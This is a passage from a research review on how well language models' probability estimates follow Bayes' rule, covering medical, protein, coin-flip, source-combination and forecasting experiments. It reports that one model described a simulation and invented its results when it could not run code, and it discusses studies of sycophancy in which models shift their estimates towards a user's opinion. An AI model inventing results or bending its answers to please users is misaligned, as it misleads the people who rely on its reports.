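The argument shows only that the heuristics beat a calculation with bad inputs, not that they are good. "Often" also allows for comparisons in which the exact calculation did as well or better. And the prior could be at fault instead of the likelihoods.

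Chen and colleagues also use the gap, together with outcomes, to help diagnose problems in larger systems built on language models. If a system is supposed to update exactly and the gap is large, the update itself has gone wrong, for example through lost evidence or an arithmetic error. If the gap is near zero and the decisions are still poor, the inputs need checking. A large gap with good decisions suggests that the model's direct judgement is better than its likelihoods, so replacing that judgement with an exact calculation would make the system worse.

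### Bad inputs without a bad picture of the world

Apart from misspecification, the inputs might be bad because the model's answers to the likelihood questions are noisy, or because the questions fail to elicit what the model has learned.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes incoherence to noise in each judgement. It borrows two theories of human judgement, in which a person answers a probability question by drawing a few samples from an underlying probability and reporting roughly the share in which the event occurred. The underlying probabilities can then be coherent even though the answers are not. When the researchers repeated questions to language models, the answers varied most for probabilities in the middle of the range and least for those near 0 and 1. Sampling would produce this pattern, just as the number of heads in ten tosses varies most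 for a fair coin.

Noise can add more error to a posterior computed with Bayes' rule than to one the model gives directly. Suppose the true share of healthy people with the patient's finding is 5%, which makes the true posterior 0.64. The model's estimates of that share average 5%, but half are 1% and half are 9%. The computed posterior is then either 0.90 or 0.50, with an average excess Brier error of 0.044. A direct answer that missed 0.64 by 10 percentage points in either direction would have an excess of 0.010. In this case, averaging many answers to the likelihood question before applying Bayes' rule would fix the problem.

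Other distortions don't average out. In the Bayesian Sampler theory, an adjustment pulls each answer towards 0.5, because a small sample is weak evidence for an extreme probability. With ten samples and a mild adjustment, a prior of 0.10 comes out on average as 0.17, likelihoods of 0.80 and 0.05 as 0.75 and 0.125, and the correct posterior of 0.64 as 0.62. Applying Bayes' rule to the distorted prior and likelihoods gives a posterior of 0.55. The direct answer of 0.62 is closer to the correct value because it is distorted only once.

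The likelihood question is hard to word when the evidence is a piece of text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that can update by Bayes' rule as it gathers information, using likelihoods from a language model. The model scores how typical an observation would be under each outcome, and the paper calls these scores "likelihood surrogates". The system also removes the current forecast from the summary the model reads before scoring. Otherwise a high forecast could raise the score for the favoured outcome, which would raise the forecast again with no new evidence.

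The system can also temper its updates by raising each likelihood ratio to a power α. With α at 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 4 becomes 2, and the patient's posterior would be 0.18. The paper doesn't assume that the likelihoods are correctly specified. Its results aren't an independent test of the correction, because α was chosen on the same sample used to report them.

Noise, wording or errors in what the model learned about the world could have made the likelihoods wrong. The cause matters to someone trying to improve the system, but not to someone who only has to choose between 0.60 and 0.31. If averaging repeated answers or rewording the questions makes the computed posteriors more accurate, at least part of the error came from the elicitation.

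### Diabetes records: more evidence and worse predictions

Pal and colleagues scored both posteriors against real diagnoses and got nearly the opposite result. They tested three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each prompt presented the measurements, such as one pregnancy and a glucose level of 106, as a fictional health profile. The models answered with one letter, T for diabetic or F for not, and the researchers used the token probabilities of that answer as the prior when the prompt gave part of the record and as the posterior when it gave all of it. They also tried asking the models to state a number, but the models often refused, probably because of safety training.

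The average squared difference between the model's posterior and the one computed with Bayes' rule was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. The square roots of these averages are about 24 percentage points for Llama and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent model. The paper also gives 30 points as the largest average difference for any model. Flash's figure of 50 is compatible with that only if most of its differences were either very small or close to 100 points. This implies that for roughly a quarter of the patients, one posterior was close to 0 and the other close to 1.

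For every model except GPT-4o, the model's direct posterior predicted the diagnosis less well than the posterior computed from its prior and likelihoods. It also did worse than the prior, which used only part of the record. With correct probabilities, further evidence can't make the expected Brier score worse. In this experiment the fault was in the direct posteriors themselves and not in the likelihoods, which the model doesn't use when it answers directly.

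Models that followed Bayes' rule more closely were also better calibrated and better at the diagnosis task, with a rank correlation of 0.96 in each case. With seven models and no ties, this means the two rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent models. Extreme answers might explain both correlations. If a model's token probabilities are always near 0 or 1, they are far from the computed posterior whenever the two disagree, and the model scores very badly whenever its answer is wrong. General ability doesn't explain the correlations, since Llama diagnosed more accurately than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

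### Why the two studies disagree

One-token answers are probably a large part of the explanation. A model that has to pick T or F can put nearly all of its probability on the better letter even when the case is uncertain. If 60% of patients with a given record have diabetes, T is the better letter, but giving it a token probability of 0.98 produces an excess Brier error of 0.144. The model also can't write out its reasoning before it answers. Chen and colleagues found that the way a model takes in evidence affects how Bayesian its updates are, and Pal and colleagues tested only one way of taking in evidence in this experiment.

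The computed posterior may also have done well because it often stayed close to the prior, which was already a better predictor than the model's updated answer. The evidence consisted of exact measurements, and the probability that a diabetic patient has a glucose level of exactly 106 is tiny. A model can't easily express such a small number, so it might have given nearly the same likelihood for diabetic and non-diabetic patients. With a prior of 0.40 and likelihood answers of 0.50 and 0.45, for example, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.43.

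The models also differ. The seven in the diabetes experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might handle the second half of the record better. Separating these explanations would require testing several ways of updating on the same records with the same current models. For now, the two results are compatible, because direct answers can be better than calculations when the likelihoods are poor and worse when the model has to answer with a single letter.

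### Fifty facts about health and lifespan

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by writing and running code, and searches for results that greatly change a language model's probabilities. The system estimates each probability by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true and counting the answers. In a February 2026 addition to the paper, the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could combine a prior with new evidence unaided. Its prior for the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was 0.96. After they added 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts to the prompt, the model's direct answer fell to 0.51, whereas an explicit update gave 0.74. They concluded that the model had completely ignored its prior, probably because it was trained to follow instructions.

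The 0.74 comes from pooling the model's answers from before and after the evidence. The calculation uses no likelihoods, so the result is not a posterior in the usual sense. Suppose the model says "true" in 30 of 30 replies before the evidence and in 15 of 30 after it. The system adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to represent initial ignorance, and gets (1 + 30 + 15) / (2 + 60) = 0.74, roughly the average of the two probabilities. The user can choose how much weight the evidence gets. Doubling the weight would give 0.66, and halving it would give 0.82. If the replies after the evidence already partly reflect the prior, pooling counts the prior twice.

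The answer Bayes' rule gives here depends on the likelihoods. If a set of 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.96. But 25 contradicting facts would be surprising if health were a strong predictor of lifespan. If the mixed set is 23 times as probable when the hypothesis is false, the correct posterior is 0.51, which is the probability the model gave. Agarwal and colleagues tested only one hypothesis on one model, and without likelihoods their test can't show that 0.51 was a mistake.

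### Larger models update more coherently

Imran and colleagues asked whether larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely. They used models trained only on next-token prediction, and measured the probabilities these models assign to text rather than asking the models to state a number. The prior for Jane Austen, for example, is the probability of her name after the words "My favourite author is". The posterior is the probability of her name after the same words when the speaker has first mentioned a preference for reading social observers. The likelihood is the probability of the words "social observers" when the prompt has already named Austen as the favourite author. They ran the model separately for each measurement.

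For two candidates, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence x, they compared two quantities:

expected update = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule, the update a model makes after seeing evidence equals the update implied by its own prior and likelihoods. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these two updates across 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. It was 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 with 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

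A correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moved its log odds by a third of the correct amount would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones, which should be 1. For the smallest and largest models in each family, it was between 0.30 and 0.48. With the slope of 0.46 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the patient's finding would raise the probability of disease from 0.10 to only 0.17, compared with 0.31 under Bayes' rule. They do not know why all the models under-update, but they suspect it is related to how improbable the pieces of evidence were. Noise may also contribute, because random errors in the expected updates flatten a fitted slope even if the true relationship is one to one.

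The choice of measure may also explain a conflict with earlier work. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest this was because the 2023 study measured consistency by the size of the errors, which can give a model a worse score for making more confident predictions.

The audit doesn't check the model's probabilities against outcomes, because there is no fact about which author an imaginary speaker prefers. The coefficient rose with scores on benchmarks of general ability, significantly on four of six. More capable models therefore tend to be more coherent, but that correlation doesn't show that the more coherent of two answers from the same model is more accurate.

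### Updates under pressure from a user

Atwell and colleagues use an audit to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. They ask the model for its posterior under three versions of the prompt. The first contains only the evidence, the second adds that an unnamed person expects the outcome to occur, and the third attributes that opinion to the user. An opinion can be legitimate evidence, so a shift after the user gives one isn't enough to show sycophancy. Comparing the second and third versions shows how much of the shift comes from the opinion being the user's. The tasks are to predict how a conversation such as a negotiation will end, and to judge whether an action is moral or whether a behaviour is socially acceptable in a particular country.

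Atwell and colleagues found sycophantic shifts in several models. These shifts moved a model's estimate closer to the computed posterior or further from it, depending on how the model updated without them. Suppose the computed posterior is 0.31. A model that reacts too weakly to evidence might give 0.20 on its own and 0.29 after the user gives an opinion, which reduces the distance from 0.11 to 0.02. A model that overreacts might go from 0.45 to 0.54 and end up further away. The researchers describe improvements like the first model's as being right for the wrong reason.

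Atwell and colleagues' two measures of sycophancy deliberately leave out outcomes, so they can't show whether departures from Bayes' rule go together with errors about the world. Their calibration method does use outcomes, and it illustrates how reducing error can create incoherence. Suppose a model gives a prior of 0.10, likelihoods of 0.80 and 0.20, and a posterior of 0.31, which are coherent, but outcomes show that the prior should have been 0.27. Correcting only the prior makes that answer more accurate, but it raises the computed posterior to 0.60 while the stated posterior stays at 0.31, so the set is no longer coherent. To avoid this, they multiply the odds of the stated posterior by the same factor as the prior odds, here 3.3, which raises the stated posterior to 0.60 as well.

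They found that calibration significantly reduced the distance from Bayes' rule, as did fine-tuning models to give answers closer to their own computed posteriors. The fine-tuning also reduced sycophancy. But if Chen and colleagues are right about misspecified likelihoods, it could pull an accurate direct answer towards an inaccurate computed one.

### Asking for the likelihoods first

An audit can also change the numbers it measures. In the hospital experiment by Vitali and Banaji, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median posterior was 0.95 when the likelihood questions came last and 1.00 when they came first. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete separation), the effect of question order was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for the 294 people who had done the same task in an earlier study. In a second experiment, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order affected both models but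 not the people. Filbry and colleagues likewise found that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, but that answers from separate conversations often conflict.

The coherent answer, 1.00, follows from the model's claim that no nurses perform surgery. The people in the earlier study tended to allow that some do, and if they were right, the incoherent 0.95 could be closer to the truth. With an even prior, 0.95 would be correct if surgery were 19 times as common among doctors as among nurses. By the squared difference, 0.95 is almost perfectly coherent with the model's likelihoods, but Zellner's gap for it is infinite.

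Both models gave a likelihood of zero for nurses in nearly every session. This makes the computed posterior 1.00 for any prior above 0, so the comparison also can't show whether the model gave its prior the right weight.

This matters for the paper's main claim, that the models are hypocritical. Vitali and Banaji told the models about a person who had heard that a man and a woman both performed surgery, and who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this statement as inaccurate and unfair. The researchers call this hypocrisy because the models' own estimates had also favoured men for such jobs. But if no nurses perform surgery, as the models had said in the hospital experiment, both people are certainly doctors, so Bayes' rule supports the low rating for accuracy.

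### How many outcomes it takes to decide

In their experiments, Shao and colleagues give the model the true prior and explain how the evidence arises. The exact posterior is correct for anyone with that information, so the model's distance from it counts as error. An audit of a model's own numbers can show only a disagreement between the posterior the model states and the one computed from its stated prior and likelihoods.

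The size of the disagreement still says how much is at stake. With q for the stated posterior, c for the computed one and b for the true one, as before, subtracting one excess Brier error from the other gives:

(q − b)² − (c − b)² = (q − c)(q + c − 2b)

An audit supplies q and c but not b. For the patient, the stated 0.60 is better than the computed posterior by 0.32 if b is 1 and worse by 0.27 if b is 0. When the two posteriors nearly agree, the first factor is small and the choice between them hardly matters. By showing where they differ, an audit can identify the cases where outcomes are worth collecting.

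The number of outcomes needed depends on how far b is from 0.45, the midpoint between the two posteriors. If b is 0.64, the expected difference in average Brier score reaches two standard errors after about 27 patients like this one. If b is 0.50, it takes about 470.

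## Artificial worlds in which the correct posterior is known

### Rules that the experimenter writes

Nobody knows the true posterior for real patients, so it can take hundreds of outcomes to find out whether the stated or the computed posterior is closer to it. An experimenter who invents the patients can calculate the true posterior. If a program makes 10% of its patients ill and gives a finding to 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, the true posterior for a patient with the finding is 0.31, and an answer of 0.60 has an excess Brier error of 0.085. The experimenter can calculate this error from a single answer, without waiting for any outcomes.

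*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to use invented problems. When a problem leaves out the prior, for example, a bad answer can mean that the model reasoned badly or that it assumed a different prior from the researchers. A complete description rules out the second explanation. The paper compares such problems to a litmus test, since there is little reason to trust a model on messier problems if it fails these. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model may calculate well from the numbers it is given and still make poor estimates of its own.

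### Whether the answers fit one distribution

Before measuring any updates, Filbry and colleagues checked whether models' probabilities obey the axioms. They wrote 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three requirements. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, a broad event must be at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. Any breach allows a Dutch book. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 35% to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% to no such blockade. A bettor could sell the model tickets on both outcomes for a total of 1.23 and pay out only 1. The model also gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, but 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%.

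When Filbry and colleagues asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that these models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared record to keep separate conversations consistent.

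The high rate across conversations doesn't mean that the errors were large, because the test counts any deviation, and probabilities that add up to 1.05 count as much as ones that add up to 1.23. The models also sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.7, so the same question asked twice could get 30% and then 35%. Some of the paired wordings are also not quite equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so it was coherent for Qwen 2.5 32B to give 70% to courts blocking certain postal-voting restrictions and 60% to courts striking them down.

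### Invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld to test a model's updating against an answer that doesn't come from the model. It generates fictional proteins and laboratory tests. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, the exact distribution of its attributes and what each test reveals. The model then reads some test results and states a probability for every protein. Each world has new names and numbers, so the model can't answer from memory.

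In the simple version, a test reveals one attribute exactly, and each attribute follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The likelihood of a result is the height of the protein's curve at that value. In one example, four proteins are equally probable before the test, which gives −1.47. The curve's height at that value is 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for one called Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The exact posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without reasoning mode, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It correctly ranked Xylocorein first and ruled out the other two proteins, but its odds for Xylocorein over Nebulase were less than 2 to 1, when they should have been 29 to 1. In reasoning mode, the same model calculated each height and answered 0.967.

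The researchers then measured the effect of such errors over a series of tests. After each result, a program used the current probabilities to choose the test expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Those probabilities came from the language model in some runs and from an exact Bayesian agent in others. A bad update could therefore also lead to a badly chosen test. The score was the probability assigned to the true protein, over 40 runs of up to six tests each.

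Without reasoning mode, all five models finished at least 30 percentage points behind the Bayesian agent. Three of them had a reasoning mode. Turning it on brought their posteriors close to the exact ones, and Gemma 4 31B matched the agent from the first test to the last. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut short when a model ran out of tokens. When reasoning, models that already had the right answer kept checking it for thousands of tokens.

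### Posteriors that have no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, a protein's attributes depend on one another in nonlinear ways and the tests are noisy. The likelihood is an average over every possible combination of attributes, and no formula gives that average. The standard method is to estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random proteins of each kind and averages the probability of the test result. The researchers used 30,000 draws to calculate their reference posterior.

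Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation. In reasoning mode but without any way to run code, it described a simulation and then made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and ruled out two proteins that were still quite possible. When they let it run Python, it wrote a correct program. The table shows its answers for one world with four proteins:

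| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Across all runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code matched the Bayesian agent. In this example its program drew a million samples, so some of the small remaining differences may come from error in the reference. Not all models invent simulation results. Gemma 4 31B identified that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

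The two answers without code rank differently depending on the measure. Filbry and colleagues use the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the stated one, the reverse of the direction in Zellner's gap, because it heavily penalises ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible. By that measure the answer with two zeros is much worse, at about 4.9 nats against 1.1 (with the zeros raised to one in a million, as the researchers do to avoid an infinite result). By squared error, summed over the four proteins, the same answer is better, at 0.19 against 0.47. Squared error suits someone who has to act on the answer now, while the KL divergence suits a long investigation, since no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

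### Twenty Questions

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The reference posterior here comes from the model's own answers. For the stated posterior, the researchers asked the model how probable it was that each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, then scaled the replies to add up to 1. For the computed posterior, they asked how probable each answer would be if the animal were a zebra, a kiwi and so on, and multiplied the likelihoods together for each animal.

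Small differences add up over a game. If ten answers each have a probability of 0.9 for one animal and 0.8 for another, the first animal ends up 3.2 times as probable as the second. A model that just rates both animals as probable fits will miss this.

The results resembled those from ProteinWorld. Without reasoning mode, every model finished at least 30 points behind an agent that updated by Bayes' rule, and the weaker models almost never identified the animal. Reasoning mode narrowed the gap for all three models that had it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

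The game is only weak evidence that a computed posterior beats a stated one even when nobody supplies the correct inputs. The model supplied its own likelihoods, but the answers also came from a language model, and its prompt was almost the same as the one the researchers used to elicit the likelihoods, so the likelihoods were bound to describe the answers well. A human answerer who wrongly believed that cassowaries can't swim would have been a harder test.

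Filbry and colleagues also compared an unaided model, which does all the updating itself, with BED-LLM, an earlier system in which the model supplies likelihoods and suggests questions while a program does the rest. BED-LLM's developers had found that it beat an unaided model. With three newer models in reasoning mode, however, the unaided model did as well as BED-LLM throughout and sometimes better. The outside calculation made up for poor updating in the older models but added little once models could reason.

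### Six reports from two sources

The tests in the simple version of ProteinWorld are independent given the protein. Shao and colleagues built worlds with dependent evidence and described the dependence exactly in the prompt. A statement is true or false, with a prior of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Two sources issue three reports each, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers vary the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0, the six reports are independent. At 1, a source's three reports always agree, so the second and third add no information. A program can list all 64 patterns of reports and calculate the exact posterior for each.

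People who build systems that combine documents often tell the model to count each source once, to avoid double counting. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this instruction, which said to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the others. They could work out the cost of the rule before asking a model anything. When the prior is 0.50 and all six reports say "true", counting each source once gives 0.775 and counting all six as independent gives 0.976, whatever the correlation. The exact posterior lies between the two or equals one of them:

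| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Exact posterior if all six say "true" | Average excess error from counting each source once | Average excess error from counting all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.976 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.892 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.829 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.030 |

Without the instruction, all but 3 of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact posterior. With it, both models followed the rule to within 0.001 in all 744 worlds with a correlation of 0, and their excess Brier error rose from almost zero to 0.044. That is about a third of the error that remains even for someone who knows the exact posterior.

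GPT-6 Luna improved with the instruction but mostly failed to follow the rule. In the worlds with a correlation of 0, the instruction cut its excess error from 0.079 to 0.065, although it matched the rule in only 165 of 744 worlds. Those matches are weak evidence that it followed the rule, because in 164 of them the rule's answer was the prior, and over half of Luna's answers in the whole experiment repeated the prior even without the instruction. With the instruction, Luna was still further from the exact posterior than Opus 5.5 and Sol, which the instruction had made worse.

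Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give too much weight to sources whose reports all agreed. It followed the instruction closely at every correlation, but the instruction's effect went from a loss of 0.030 when the reports were independent to a gain of 0.030 when they were copies. So the instruction helps a model that follows the rule faithfully only if the model's own way of combining reports is worse than the rule, and checking whether the model obeys can't establish that. A model that departs from the rule can gain even when its own way is better. Qwen 2.5 32B rarely matched the rule, and the instruction brought it closer to the exact posterior even when the reports were independent, although its own answers in that case already had a smaller error than the rule's.

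Opus 5.5 and Sol reasoned before answering, while Luna and Haiku ran with their reasoning modes off. Luna and Haiku are also cheaper models, so differences between the two pairs can't be attributed to reasoning alone. A later run with Haiku comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Haiku had been writing some working before its answers even with its thinking mode off. When the researchers told it not to show any reasoning, its average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. They ran this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory, but it is consistent with the ProteinWorld results.

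### Coins with an unknown bias

An experimenter can also know the rules and keep some of them from the model. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied small open models predicting coin flips. They measured the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" after 50 different openings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's true bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always landed the same way. Showing the models example flips worked better than describing the bias. Three flips brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, but even 100 didn't make them match it.

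Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and go wrong mostly because of bad priors. But to make Bayes' rule fit, they had to discount earlier flips. Their formula multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ at 1, all flips count equally, which is correct for a coin whose bias never changes. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. The researchers call the discount slight, but at 0.47 the latest flip alone determines more than half of the estimate.

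Discounting older flips makes predictions worse when a coin's bias is fixed, but it can improve them when the bias changes. In the sequence Gupta and colleagues used to study discounting, the first 50 flips come from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. Exact Bayesian updating on the wrong assumption of a single coin gives heads a probability of about 0.50 by the end, because about half the flips were heads. Its expected excess Brier error on the next flip is 0.064. A moderate discount, with γ at 0.88, reduces this to 0.012. If the coin had landed heads 25% of the time from the start, the single-coin calculation would have an excess of only 0.002, and the same discount would still have 0.012. A heavy discount, with γ at 0.47, discards so much evidence that its excess is 0.068, slightly worse than the single-coin calculation even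 after the switch.

### Inferring a hidden cause and using it

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 coin flips, one per message, and asked for the next flip as a multiple-choice question. The smaller models' probabilities stayed too close to 0.50, while the larger models' probabilities often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The multiple-choice format may be partly responsible for the extreme probabilities, as with the one-letter diagnoses of diabetes.

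The main finding of Samanta and colleagues concerns a harder task. The model reads how an unknown user rated a series of films and has to infer which of four types the user belongs to, then predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced the titles and genres with anonymous labels. They measured how far the model's answers were from the exact ones by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. On their scale, 0 means the distributions are identical and 100 means they don't overlap. The four Qwen 2.5 models show the pattern most clearly:

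| Parameters | Distance from the exact posterior over user types | Distance from the exact prediction of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| 7 billion | 56 | 50 |
| 14 billion | 51 | 57 |
| 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

Larger models inferred the type of user better, but their predicted ratings were further from the exact prediction. The second trend may arise partly because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for each film, while the exact calculation used the full distribution of ratings. If a type gives a film four stars on average, all its users may give four stars, or half may give three and half five. A model that put all its probability on four stars could therefore be far from the exact prediction without having made an avoidable mistake.

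There is better evidence that the models failed to use what they had inferred. When the researchers put the model's best guess about the user's type into the question, several models predicted ratings more accurately. The same thing happened in a medical task, where simulated patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, but their errors in judging the urgency of the case had hardly fallen. Several models did better when the prompt named the style they had inferred.

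Neither the medical task nor a task in which models judged disputes posted on Reddit has an exact posterior. Samanta and colleagues could still test for bias in the Reddit task by presenting the same facts in different ways. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked with a simulated poster than when they just read the facts. All seven models are from older families, and their probabilities came from answer letters, so these results provide little evidence about current models in reasoning mode.

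### Combining text and images

In the protein and source experiments, models that updated more exactly also got closer to the truth. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, found that accuracy and Bayesian weighting can come apart. They asked nine models to estimate quantities, such as the straight-line distance between the two ends of a path through a maze, from text, from an image or from both. If each kind of input gives an unbiased estimate with independent, normally distributed errors, the best way to combine the two is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

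weight on text = (1 / variance of text estimate) / (1 / variance of text estimate + 1 / variance of image estimate)

GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect on the mazes from text alone. Its error was 0.01 times the error from always guessing the middle of the range, compared with 0.2 times from images alone. On the assumptions above, the image should get a weight of about 1/400, but it still affected the model's combined estimates. GPT-5 Mini was one of the most accurate models overall, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed this weakness.

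Ma and colleagues also scored whether models changed their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule implies, for example by relying more on typical past values when the image was blurred. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, about 12 out of 15, despite its poor weighting of text and images. Because the score counts only the direction of a change, a model gets full credit for relying slightly less on a blurred image, even if it should have almost ignored the image.

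Llama 4 Maverick did better than the Bayesian combination. This is possible because the formula uses only the two separate estimates, not everything in the prompt. It is optimal only among weighted averages of those estimates, and only if its assumptions about the errors hold. A model given the text and image together can use them in other ways, such as giving the image more weight for some mazes than for others. Ma and colleagues found that a flexible nonlinear method predicted Maverick's combined estimates from its separate ones better than any weighted average did.

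### Correct likelihoods and the conflict with natural data

In ProteinWorld and in the main experiment on shared sources, the prompt contains the correct prior and likelihoods, so exact updating is best by construction. Chen and colleagues attribute the success of non-Bayesian updates in their study to wrong likelihoods, but a heuristic can't beat Bayes' rule for that reason in these worlds.

This removes most of the apparent conflict between Chen and colleagues and Filbry and colleagues, and both results could hold for the same model. In a real clinic, a stated posterior of 0.60 may be closer to the truth than the computed 0.31 if the model's 20% figure overstates how many healthy people show the finding. In an invented world where the prompt sets that figure at 20%, the answer of 0.60 is wrong.

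Artificial worlds can show the effect that Chen and colleagues describe when experimenters withhold some of the rules. For example, when the coin changes halfway, moderate discounting beats exact updating that assumes a single coin. Shao and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the exact correlation with one of four verbal levels and left out the related parameters. Opus 5.5 and Sol had matched the exact posterior in all 998 of these worlds when they had the numbers, but without them they matched it in 319 and 435, respectively. That posterior was still calculated from the missing numbers, so a departure from it was not necessarily a mistake.

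None of these experiments settles whether a model's stated posterior is more accurate than the one computed by Bayes' rule from its stated prior and likelihoods. To settle this, a researcher would hide the rules of a world that resembles something the model knows about, ask the model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, and score both posteriors against the hidden rules. Twenty Questions comes closest to this test, but the likelihoods there could hardly be wrong.

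The difference between given and guessed likelihoods doesn't explain the diabetes experiment by Pal and colleagues, where the computed posterior usually did better even though the models had to guess the likelihoods. ProteinWorld makes it more plausible that the lack of reasoning was part of the cause, since models that answer without reasoning update badly even when given the correct likelihoods.

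## Forecasts of real events: whether making probabilities coherent makes them more accurate

### Guaranteed losses and guaranteed improvements

Nobody can supply the correct likelihoods for an election or a stock price, so a direct forecast that departs from Bayes' rule may still be more accurate than one calculated with it. Two classical arguments seem to count against this, since both show that incoherent probabilities have a defect that anyone can find without waiting for the outcome.

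Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and Bruno de Finetti (1937) treated a probability as the price at which an agent would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss, exists against a set of such prices if and only if they are incoherent. Filbry and colleagues' test recorded only whether a Dutch book existed, not its size. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures the size as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. If an agent gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A, the bettor sells the agent half a ticket on each for a total of 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whichever occurs, for a profit of 0.05.

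This profit measures incoherence, which can be small when the error is large, or large when the error is small. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.5. An agent that gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to not-A is coherent, so no one can guarantee a profit by betting against it. But a bettor who knows the true probability can charge it 0.90 for a ticket on A that is worth 0.50 on average. The incoherent agent would pay only 0.60 for the same ticket.

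The other argument is about accuracy instead of money. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. James Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), extended the result to other measures of accuracy and presented it as a reason for coherence that doesn't depend on betting. The table shows the total squared error of some probabilities for A and not-A:

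| Probability of A | Probability of not-A | Error if A happens | Error if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 |

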